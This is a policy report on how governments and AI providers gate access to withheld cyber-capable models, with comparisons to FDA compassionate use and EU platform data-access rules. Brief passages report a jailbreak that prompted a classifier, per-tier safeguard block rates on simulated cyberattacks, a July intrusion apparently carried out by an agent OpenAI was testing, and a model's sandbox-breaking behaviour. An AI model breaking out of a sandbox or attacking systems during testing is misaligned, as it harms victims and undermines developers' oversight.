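The administration met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. They argued that secrecy helps the largest companies because their competitors don't know the rules.

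Businesses that wanted early access had a similar problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme in September as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, but found that outsiders were confused about how it worked. A utility that does not know the criteria cannot tell whether to apply, improve its security first or give up.

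The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public could not tell which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then the administration had also taken up a lighter form of oversight. On 29 September six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called this corporate "self-policing". A new government task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days, or until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

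Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for its controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of these milestones covers how a hospital or researcher can become a trusted partner. The government still helps choose some users, since Anthropic and officials together review applications for the company's most sensitive cyber tier.

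### Disputes over the evidence

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed the June directive had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that any risks were also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. RUSI reports that a group of technology and security leaders wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, asking them to lift the controls and assess AI risks openly in future.

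Anthropic's tests support Stamos. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others could check it with models already on sale.

According to Axios, the administration replied that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. If true, that would be a reason to put pressure on Anthropic, but it does not answer the claim that the technique gave attackers nothing new. The government may have had secret evidence against that claim, but then it could at least have shown the evidence to Anthropic.

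A jailbreak is also a strange reason to exclude people by nationality, since an American criminal could use the same prompts. The worry about a partner with Chinese links would better explain an export ban, though Semafor does not report that this worry led to the directive.

The settlement led to more refusals for users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If Stamos is right, the change made Fable less useful to defenders and barely hindered attackers.

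### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration created a licensing system without asking Congress. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it was in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request two weeks later. The think tank gives two examples of possible abuse. A president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

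The government's answer is in the June order, which makes participation voluntary and disclaims compulsory licensing. But the disclaimer covers only its own section of the order, and the Commerce Department acted under its separate export-control powers. Lutnick also undercut the answer when he announced in his 26 June letter that a licence would "no longer be required" for the listed organisations. GovCon Wire quotes him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

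The think tank accepts some state control. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to a president being able to restrict a model alone and in secret. It wants Congress to let the executive impose temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

### Allies and researchers left outside

The directive treated allies and adversaries alike. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the ban on foreign nationals covered British researchers too. Chatham House argues that shutting out such institutes weakens the evidence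 governments would need in a shared crisis.

RUSI expects other countries to respond by building their own models or adopting open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. That would undermine the policy, because the US government can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This may not happen, and building a competitive model is hard, but an ally that has suddenly lost access has good reason to want an alternative.

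RUSI also warns that a provider negotiating alone is easy to pressure. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which made it hard for the company to refuse further requests. If published standards applied to every company, each could cite them when officials asked for more.

The administration did not directly answer the allies' complaint in June. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had worked diligently for two weeks to protect American leadership and security. Fable's quick return, after 19 days, answers part of the criticism, but it helped foreign defenders less because they had to wait for a further decision about Mythos. At the G7 summit, governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could admit some allies but would exclude other countries.

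### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI cooperated with the government but wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI sells these tools, so its objection is to be expected. Still, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, so the delay probably held back useful defensive work.

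OpenAI accepted the preview because it thought this was the best way to get a broad release within weeks, which it did get. The White House said only that it was continuing to work with AI companies on the challenges of the technology, and did not promise to treat the arrangement as temporary.

### What criteria, appeals and courts would add

Officials could publish what an organisation must do to become a trusted partner, and what triggers a review, while keeping their test questions classified so that developers could not train models to pass them. RUSI contrasts the June order with the EU's AI Act, in which anyone can read the provisions that let the EU's AI Office demand information and evaluate models. Public criteria would help applicants, and would make favouritism easier to spot because a rejected applicant could compare itself with those admitted.

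An appeal would let someone other than the official who made the decision review the facts. In June, Anthropic had to persuade the same department that had imposed the ban, and the talks lasted more than two weeks. An independent technical panel with a deadline of, say, five days could have tested whether weaker models reproduced Amazon's results.

The panel would need a standard for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But these companies would be writing the standard officials use to judge them, so the government should not simply adopt it.

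Courts can decide whether an official had the legal power to act and gave adequate reasons, and their rulings bind the government. But courts are slow. Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply-chain label was still under way in July, months after the dispute began, and a 19-day ban would probably end before any final judgment. Judicial review would matter more for the next ban, because officials who expected a judge to read their reasons would have to write them down.

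## Whether qualified applicants receive access

A duty to supply would add little except paperwork if providers already admit nearly everyone who qualifies, but the voluntary programmes are failing if they turn away many qualified people or leave them waiting. Finding out which is true requires knowing how many qualified people applied to each programme and how many got in. Most figures Anthropic and OpenAI have announced are for other things, such as invitations, plans and software flaws.

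### What the announced figures count

Project Glasswing began with nearly 50 partners, and on 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. Arora (2026), in *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries*, put the total at roughly 200 participants. But Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* notes that the newcomers still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use Mythos. Anthropic had therefore chosen roughly 200 organisations, but fewer may have been able to use the model.

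OpenAI's largest figure is a target for Trusted Access for Cyber, which it said in April it was scaling to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed. Only the higher tiers would receive GPT-5.4-Cyber, the more permissive model. Axios reported that it would go first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and that OpenAI expected onboarding to take time. Even if OpenAI met its target, most of those admitted may have had only the lower tier.

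In late May, about six weeks after Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program opened, the newsletter AppSec Santa identified three member companies, Lyrie.ai, IRONSCALES and MIND, and called the first cohort "tiny". The newsletter's author had just applied. There may be more members, because they don't have to announce that they have joined.

Anthropic's figure also counts organisations, whereas OpenAI's "thousands" counts individuals. Anthropic accepts one application per organisation. Glasswing members have since moved to Specialized Access, which allows each organisation up to 25 users, so 200 organisations could mean anything from 200 to 5,000 people. Anthropic's programme therefore looks much smaller than OpenAI's in the announcements, though the number of people using each could be similar.

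| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Nearly 50 | Organisations in Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| April | Thousands of individuals, hundreds of teams | The planned size of Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI |
| May | 3 | Companies known to have joined the Cyber Verification Program | AppSec Santa |
| June | About 150 | Further organisations invited to Glasswing | Anthropic |
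| June | More than 100 | US organisations that the government cleared for Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
| August | "A limited set" | Individuals who lost Daybreak Blue | OpenAI |

### What members do with their access

The best evidence that members use their access is the number of flaws they have found. Between April and July 2026, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Anthropic's figures in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source code by October. More than 33,000 of the total, about a quarter, were of high or critical severity. The company thinks these figures are too low because only some partners supplied data.

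These figures still don't show how many partners were active. If 129,000 flaws were spread evenly over 200 organisations, each would have found 645. But if, hypothetically, ten large software companies had found 120,000 of them, the other 190 would have averaged about 47, and some might have found none.

What admitted applicants can do also depends on their tier. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for Defense Access blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed four. The safeguards for Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34.

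Anthropic designed Defense Access for investigating incidents and checking flaws, so a low score on simulated attacks doesn't mean the tier has failed. But individuals can't get Red Team Access, and an independent researcher who tests systems by attacking them would be blocked most of the time on Defense Access. A provider that published only its total admissions would still count this researcher as supplied.

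### Hospitals, maintainers and other small users

In June Anthropic invited power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers, sectors that Glasswing had mostly left out. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing by the number of people affected is sensible when selecting a few organisations, but it works against small ones. An attack on a town's water utility, a small bank or a single hospital could hardly affect that many people, so the inclusion of healthcare providers is weak evidence that ordinary hospitals received access.

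Small organisations have had a better chance of getting access since October, when Anthropic opened Defense Access to companies, nonprofits, universities, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers. Anthropic expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify. But eligibility doesn't guarantee access. Daniel Stenberg signed Anthropic's contract and then waited weeks for an account.

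OpenAI's April plan would instead reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities through managed security companies, sector bodies, security vendors and programmes that CISA supports. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from using it to serve clients, so the number of hospitals that benefit will depend largely on the security companies in its partner programme.

Membership figures would exclude these hospitals and the Claude Enterprise customers who use Mythos 5.2 through the code scanner Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program, an arrangement described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A low membership figure could therefore understate how many organisations get some protection from a withheld model.

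Money may help the smallest users apply. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* lists the security companies Socket and Semgrep among the first recipients of the company's $10 million in credits. By September OpenAI was offering defenders $1 billion, as Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is, offers $1 billion* (2026). The amount that hospitals and maintainers spend would be a better measure of supply than the amount on offer.

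Life scientists probably depend on vetting more than cyber defenders do. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks. But Anthropic's application route for biology is newer than its cyber one. In September the company was still promising to open enrolment, and by 10 November organisations could apply, according to Help Net Security. By early December, uninvited biosecurity laboratories had therefore been able to apply for at most about three months.

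### Complaints about refusals

Many complaints are about models refusing requests, not providers rejecting applications. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from models. Hugging Face's responders had the same problem during the July intrusion, which was apparently the work of an agent that OpenAI was testing, according to *When guardrails go wrong*.

This was a serious failure for a high-need user, though a vetted access programme might still have admitted Hugging Face. It also shows that admission rates reveal little about people who never apply, some of whom may stop trying. In July, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les chercheurs* (2026) reported that security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open-source alternatives, some of them Chinese. Researchers who leave without applying won't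 appear in any provider's list of refusals.

### Defenders outside the United States

In April, OpenAI described its cyber product to members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) also describes a demonstration for about 50 US federal cyber staff, and cites a source who said that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. Seeing a demonstration does not give anyone access, but by May OpenAI was granting European organisations access to models including GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Cole reported in *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* (2026).

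Anthropic's June invitations went to organisations in more than 15 countries. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, the company did not name the countries or the new partners. Arora lists 14 countries named in press reports, including India, Japan, Germany and France. The reported recipients included Samsung, SK Telecom, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but no Japanese organisation.

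That list is incomplete. It omits Britain, although Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 10 June that the telecom company BT had become the first British firm to join Glasswing publicly. In India, a small number of organisations received Mythos Preview, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* describes them as undisclosed, so an Indian bank would have had no public list to check for competitors with access.

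An invitation in June also didn't guarantee access to later models. The US directive of 12 June ended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organisations, according to the unofficial guide on mythos.one. But on 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for US government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

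The exclusion of foreign organisations over the summer is poor evidence about whether Anthropic is willing to supply them. Anthropic had invited foreign organisations before the US government intervened, and a duty to supply could not have helped them while the government forbade access. Judging voluntary supply abroad would require separating the applicants Anthropic rejected from those the government did not let it serve.

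### The users who lost Daybreak Blue

On 19 August 2026, users reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. One had completed verification on 11 August and had been using the model normally. Another had lost access after one day. Several had received no warning, and the application page now prompted them to start again.

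OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. It had emailed them instructions. OpenAI did not say how many users or which countries were affected, and the users did not say where they were. About a dozen posts describe the loss of access, although some may come from the same people.

Several users who followed the instructions failed the new check or could not start it. One reported that the system locked them out after three attempts. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue, re-verification now says ineligible* (2026) describes the case of a user who had held access for more than a month. Support confirmed that the technical issue had caused the loss and told the user to reapply, but the new check found the user ineligible. Support then said it could not restore the earlier result or change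 the new one.

It is unclear what the fault was. On its help page, OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. This suggests that the fault may have let in people who did not meet the requirements, and that OpenAI deliberately removed them. In that case, some of the later rejections may have been correct. The forum reply sounds more as if access had lapsed by accident, which would mean that OpenAI may have shut out qualified defenders and then failed to let them back in.

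OpenAI apologised and called the disruption its own error. But it promised only to review new applications under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Users could not appeal, and support could not tell them why they had failed. Someone investigating an attack could have lost access to the model overnight, with no right to keep it while OpenAI checked their account. OpenAI could have allowed this, although it would have been risky if some users were not genuine defenders.

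Appeals processes were already weak before these programmes existed. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six AI developers and found that few had adequate appeals for researchers whose accounts they suspended. They recommended a fast-track procedure. OpenAI's handling of the August cases suggests that this advice still applied two years later.

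The episode doesn't show that OpenAI rejects qualified defenders as a matter of policy. Users who got back in had little reason to post about it, so we can't tell from the forum what share failed. A provider with a legal duty to supply would also have software faults, but the law could require it to give notice and a reason, and to have somebody review the case by a deadline.

### Aspen Digital's five questions

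Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the cable company Comcast propose a public framework for access in a paper for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. They model it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and allows time for a fix before publishing. They worry that AI companies choosing recipients privately will overlook whole sectors, because no company knows all the technology used in communications, energy and finance. A firm with early access could also gain an advantage over its competitors. Comcast has an interest in this argument, since a large network operator would be a natural candidate for access.

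The framework would have to answer five questions. The table sets them against what Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed by early December.

| Question | What the two providers disclose |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Anthropic publishes conditions for each cyber tier, and OpenAI publishes the factors it weighs. Anthropic did not name all of Glasswing's members. |
| What must participants do? | Both publish rules on security, data retention and authorised targets. |
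| How does access grow? | Both announce expansions as they make them. |
| Who convenes and coordinates? | Each runs its own programme. The US government helps review Anthropic's most sensitive tier. |
| Who defines the rules? | Each provider writes its own rules and decides whether a customer has broken them. |

The providers do best on the first two questions. A security firm can now read Anthropic's conditions and judge whether to apply, whereas under Glasswing it had to wait for an invitation. The providers do worst on the last two. Garg and his colleagues want existing bodies, such as councils of companies from one sector, to help coordinate access. They also want clear thresholds for misuse and consequences set in advance. They argue that none of this needs heavy regulation or a new licensing system.

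A provider that reviews applications has to choose who gets access. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be in the business of "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Published criteria make a provider's choices easier to check, but they don't remove the need to choose.

The comparison with vulnerability disclosure may also be too optimistic. If a software company ignores a researcher, the researcher can publish the flaw, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. A hospital that Anthropic turns down has no similar leverage, so fair rules may develop less readily without outside pressure. All five questions are also about procedure, so a provider could answer all of them publicly and still admit hardly anyone.

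### Measurements that would settle the question

The first step is to count the people and organisations that are eligible. Anthropic's estimate that "hundreds of thousands" will need advanced cyber tools combines organisations, researchers and maintainers. A useful count would separate these groups and apply each tier's published conditions. Providers can count their applicants, but they can't see who was put off applying. An independent researcher could randomly sample widely used software packages and ask their maintainers whether they applied and what happened.

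Providers would then need to publish admission rates for each kind of applicant. Suppose 900 large companies apply and 810 get in, while 100 small hospitals and maintainers apply and 20 get in. The overall rate is 83%, even though 80% of the small applicants did not get in. The figures should also show which tier applicants were admitted to, since Defense Access and Red Team Access allow very different work.

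Waiting times are easier to measure, but the companies have mostly published targets. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* gives a target of two business days. Red Team reviews may take a few weeks, during which qualifying organisations get Defense Access. OpenAI's help page gives no time for a final decision. A provider should report the typical wait and include applications it has not yet decided, because otherwise it could look fast by leaving difficult applications undecided.

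The reasons for refusal would show which remedy might work. A grant could help a utility refused for weak login security, but not one that the government had barred. A duty to supply would make the most difference to qualified applicants whom the provider considered unprofitable or inconvenient. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that developers can favour less commercially threatening research. Providers are unlikely to record such reasons candidly, so an outside reviewer would need to examine a sample of rejected applications.

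The last measurement is the time from approval until the user first gets the model to do the work described in the application. A legal deadline could shorten the wait if the provider takes two months to set up the account, but forcing the provider to approve more people won't help an approved researcher whose university takes two months to clear them.

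## How permissions and duties to supply have worked in medicine, platform data and competition law

No legislature has yet imposed a duty to supply withheld AI capabilities, but existing laws deal with other companies that hold something outsiders need. American law lets seriously ill patients ask for unapproved medicines and leaves the manufacturer free to refuse. The European Union requires the largest online platforms to give data to researchers. Competition law occasionally forces a dominant company to deal with a rival. These rules were written for drugs, social media, newspapers and cars, so most of the parallels with AI are inferences from how the rules work. The exception is the EU's data rule, which *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) applies to OpenAI.

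### Unapproved medicines: patients may ask, manufacturers may refuse

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to approve a medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. A seriously ill patient who has no good alternative and can't join a clinical trial may still get an unapproved drug through expanded access, also called compassionate use. For a single patient there are four steps:

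1. A doctor concludes that no approved treatment is satisfactory and that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease.
2. The doctor asks the manufacturer for the drug. If the company agrees, it lets the FDA consult its confidential file on the drug.
3. The doctor applies to the FDA, and an ethics board reviews the plan. The FDA has 30 days to object, and in an emergency it can give permission by telephone.
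4. The manufacturer supplies the drug, and the doctor reports what happened to the patient.

The FDA must also be satisfied that the treatment won't impede clinical trials. *Let It Grow*, a guide from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, adds that manufacturers must publish their policies on such requests, including how to apply, how they judge applications and when they will answer, though they don't have to grant the requests.

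Congress passed the Right to Try Act in 2018 to let some patients skip the third step. The Act covers people who have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments, can't join a trial of the drug and give written consent. The drug must have finished the first phase of human testing, which mainly checks safety in a small group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the manufacturer must also still be developing the drug, and the FDA must not have put it on hold. If the patient and drug qualify, the doctor and the company can go ahead without asking the FDA or an ethics board.

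The manufacturer still decides whether to supply a drug. A year after the Act took effect, RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA had launched a website clarifying that manufacturers need not provide their drugs. The Act also protects manufacturers from lawsuits for refusing.

### What the FDA's figures count

The FDA allows almost all the requests for expanded access that it receives. The table adds up emergency and non-emergency single-patient requests for drugs and biological products from the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*.

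| Fiscal year | Requests received | Allowed to proceed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,911 | 1,877 | 98.2% |
| 2020 | 9,326 | 9,284 | 99.5% |
| 2021 | 2,364 | 2,351 | 99.5% |
| 2022 | 2,486 | 2,441 | 98.2% |
| 2023 | 2,342 | 2,314 | 98.8% |

The peak in 2020 came mostly from emergency requests for biological products and probably reflects Covid. Over the five years the FDA allowed 99.1% of requests, but it starts counting at the third step, after the manufacturer has answered at the second. In an invented example, 1,100 patients ask a company for a drug, the company agrees to supply 100 of them, and the FDA allows 99 of those requests. The FDA's approval rate is 99%, although only 9% of the patients who asked got both permission and a supplier.

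The figures for Right to Try are much smaller and not directly comparable, because they count products. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 products from the end of May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. Each product may have gone to one patient or to hundreds. According to the FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022), manufacturers have to report the number of patients and doses, but the public table leaves those numbers out. After the first year, RAPS knew of only two patients who had publicly said they used the law, though it thought hundreds more might follow.

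Low use doesn't prove that the Act failed. The FDA already allowed nearly every request for expanded access, so doctors and companies could keep using a process they knew, and some patients who might have used Right to Try probably got their drug that way. But this also means that the Act removed a step that had stopped few people. If refusals by manufacturers were the larger obstacle, the Act could do little about them, because it left manufacturers free to refuse.

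### Why manufacturers say no

A manufacturer may have made only enough of a drug for its own trials, and some biological products take months to produce. It may also worry that fewer patients will join its trials, because those who can get the drug elsewhere have less reason to risk receiving a placebo. Supplying patients one at a time takes staff time, and the company can generally recover only its direct costs. Very sick patients may also die after taking the drug, which can lead to a lawsuit or raise doubts about its safety while the FDA is still reviewing it.

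Congress dealt with the last of these worries. Under Right to Try, a manufacturer is not liable unless it acts recklessly, with gross negligence or with intent to harm, and the FDA may use patients' outcomes against a drug only if they are critical to judging its safety. According to its public table, the FDA did not use the outcomes for any of the products. The Act does not address scarce stock. The Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018) says the law eliminates some concerns, addresses others and leaves others alone, and quotes four former FDA commissioners who feared that the bill would "erode protections for vulnerable patients".

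Like drug companies, AI providers have reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and they gain little from small customers. Limited stock is less of a problem for them, because a hosted model can serve one more maintainer without taking access away from another, as long as there is enough computing power. They also have no close equivalent of a clinical trial losing its volunteers.

Drug companies feared that bad results would count against them, so Congress restricted how the FDA could use patients' outcomes. That approach would not suit external evaluation of AI. An AI company might supply evaluators more willingly if regulators promised to ignore the findings, but the evaluation would then have little point.

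### The Abigail Alliance ruling

Abigail Burroughs, a student with cancer, died in 2001 after failing to get experimental drugs. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA, arguing that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed the first phase of testing.

In 2006 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Alliance, 2–1. The full court reversed that decision in 2007, 8–2. Citing a long record of government drug regulation, the majority held that a right to experimental drugs was not deeply rooted in the nation's history and traditions, the test American courts use for fundamental rights that the Constitution does not list. The dissenters thought the right to try to save one's own life had deep enough roots to meet that test. The Supreme Court declined to hear the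 case.

The Alliance wanted to stop the FDA from blocking patients from buying drugs from willing sellers. It did not ask the court to make anyone sell, so a victory would have given the patients only permission to buy. A defender who challenged a government ban on a model would be in the same position.

### Where a drug differs from a model

A drug mainly endangers the person who takes it. A dying patient can weigh and accept that danger, which is the moral basis of Right to Try. The victims of a cyberattack haven't agreed to the risk, and a defender who signs a consent form can't accept it for them. Removing the government's check is therefore easier to defend for medicines than for a model that can carry out attacks.

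The benefits also spread further, since a repaired flaw in a widely used software library protects everyone who installs the update, while an experimental drug helps one patient. The medical record is therefore a poor guide to whether society should compel supply, but a better one to what happens when lawmakers remove the government's barrier and leave the decision to the supplier.

The publication rule for manufacturers would be easy to copy. A law could require AI providers to publish their criteria, response times and a contact for requests, without obliging them to admit anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of this, so the law would mainly help by holding providers to it and by covering those that publish less.

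### Platform data: a duty with a regulator in between

Social media researchers relied on data that platforms supplied voluntarily, and their work suffered when platforms withdrew some of it. X, then called Twitter, ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes a growing mismatch since then between the demand for independent evidence and the data researchers can get. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, writes in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that relying on platforms' voluntary initiatives had limited what researchers could do.

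Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data, which had previously depended on the companies' goodwill. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service without first going through a regulator. Only vetted researchers who study "systemic risks", for example to elections or to children's health, can get internal data, such as which posts a user saw or the results of an experiment with the recommendation system.

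The Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act, vets researchers in place of the platform. The coordinator responsible is the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, and for most of the largest platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the regulator in their own country. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages those in the EU to apply through their own regulator because it expects so many applications. That regulator gives an opinion, but Coimisiún na Meán decides. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

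The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. The article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, allows it to do so on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that handing the data over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service or in the protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. It cannot object on the grounds that supplying the data is unprofitable or that the study might embarrass it. A platform that objects has to propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

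### The delegated act of 2025

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set out the detailed procedure. Regulators check that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and have disclosed their funding. Applicants must also explain why they need the particular data and show that they can keep it secure. Platforms publish catalogues of the data they hold to help researchers decide what to request, but researchers may also request data that the catalogues omit.

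The regulator decides whether the platform sends researchers a copy of the data or lets them work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. The Commission expressly says that commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse access, though they may justify stricter security. The platform must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and it may not restrict which analytical tools the researchers use. It must tell the regulator within three working days that access has begun.

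Section 311 of the US House draft has almost none of this. Its "reasonable controls" let the provider decide what counts as access, whereas the Commission's rules put a regulator in charge of the terms and require access that serves the research. Residence also matters less under the Commission's rules, since researchers outside the EU can apply, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

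### A year without a known approval

Strong rules have so far produced very little access to internal data. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. There were still no approvals on 16 September, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. That account is second-hand, and an approval may have come since.

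Vermeulen and Lemoine appear to contradict this. They write that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using its vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries harm news sites, but AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, which it made in the first week.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives the fullest published account of a failed application. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work in the Netherlands, applied with a colleague on the opening day for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application about 80 working days later on five of seven points. It wanted more detail on their security, their independence from commercial interests, the data they needed and what they would publish. It also rejected their proof that they were researchers because the documents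 were not in a language it accepts.

They don't blame the regulator much. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure, but they still misjudged it, treating a legal application like a grant proposal. They now advise others to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and describe the process as "an institutional application with a researcher's face". Applicants from several universities may need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak. The authorization gap that Lavinda found in AI research programmes would therefore remain under a legal duty to supply, and might grow, because the institution has to do its part before the researcher can apply.

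The slow start may be because regulators published much of their guidance after the first researchers had applied, the applicants were learning too, and one national authority handles most of the large platforms. Some of this should improve. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that a Commission official at a meeting in Paris in November described the change as a move from voluntary supply to obligation, but said regulators and researchers still had to learn each other's ways of working. The Commission opened a wider evaluation of the Act on 4 December and aims to finish it by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

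### Enforcement against X

Access to public data has a longer record. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X had misled users with its paid "verified" badges, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers from collecting that data themselves, for instance with software that copies web pages.

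The decision shows that the EU will punish a company for frustrating access, whereas the American draft gives nobody the power to do so. But it doesn't test the vetted route, because no application has been approved and regulators have therefore had no request to send that a platform could defy. The Commission opened its proceedings against X in December 2023, so researchers waited about two years for a decision. By then the Commission had already accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress.

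### What Article 40 would give researchers at OpenAI

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's countermeasures work.

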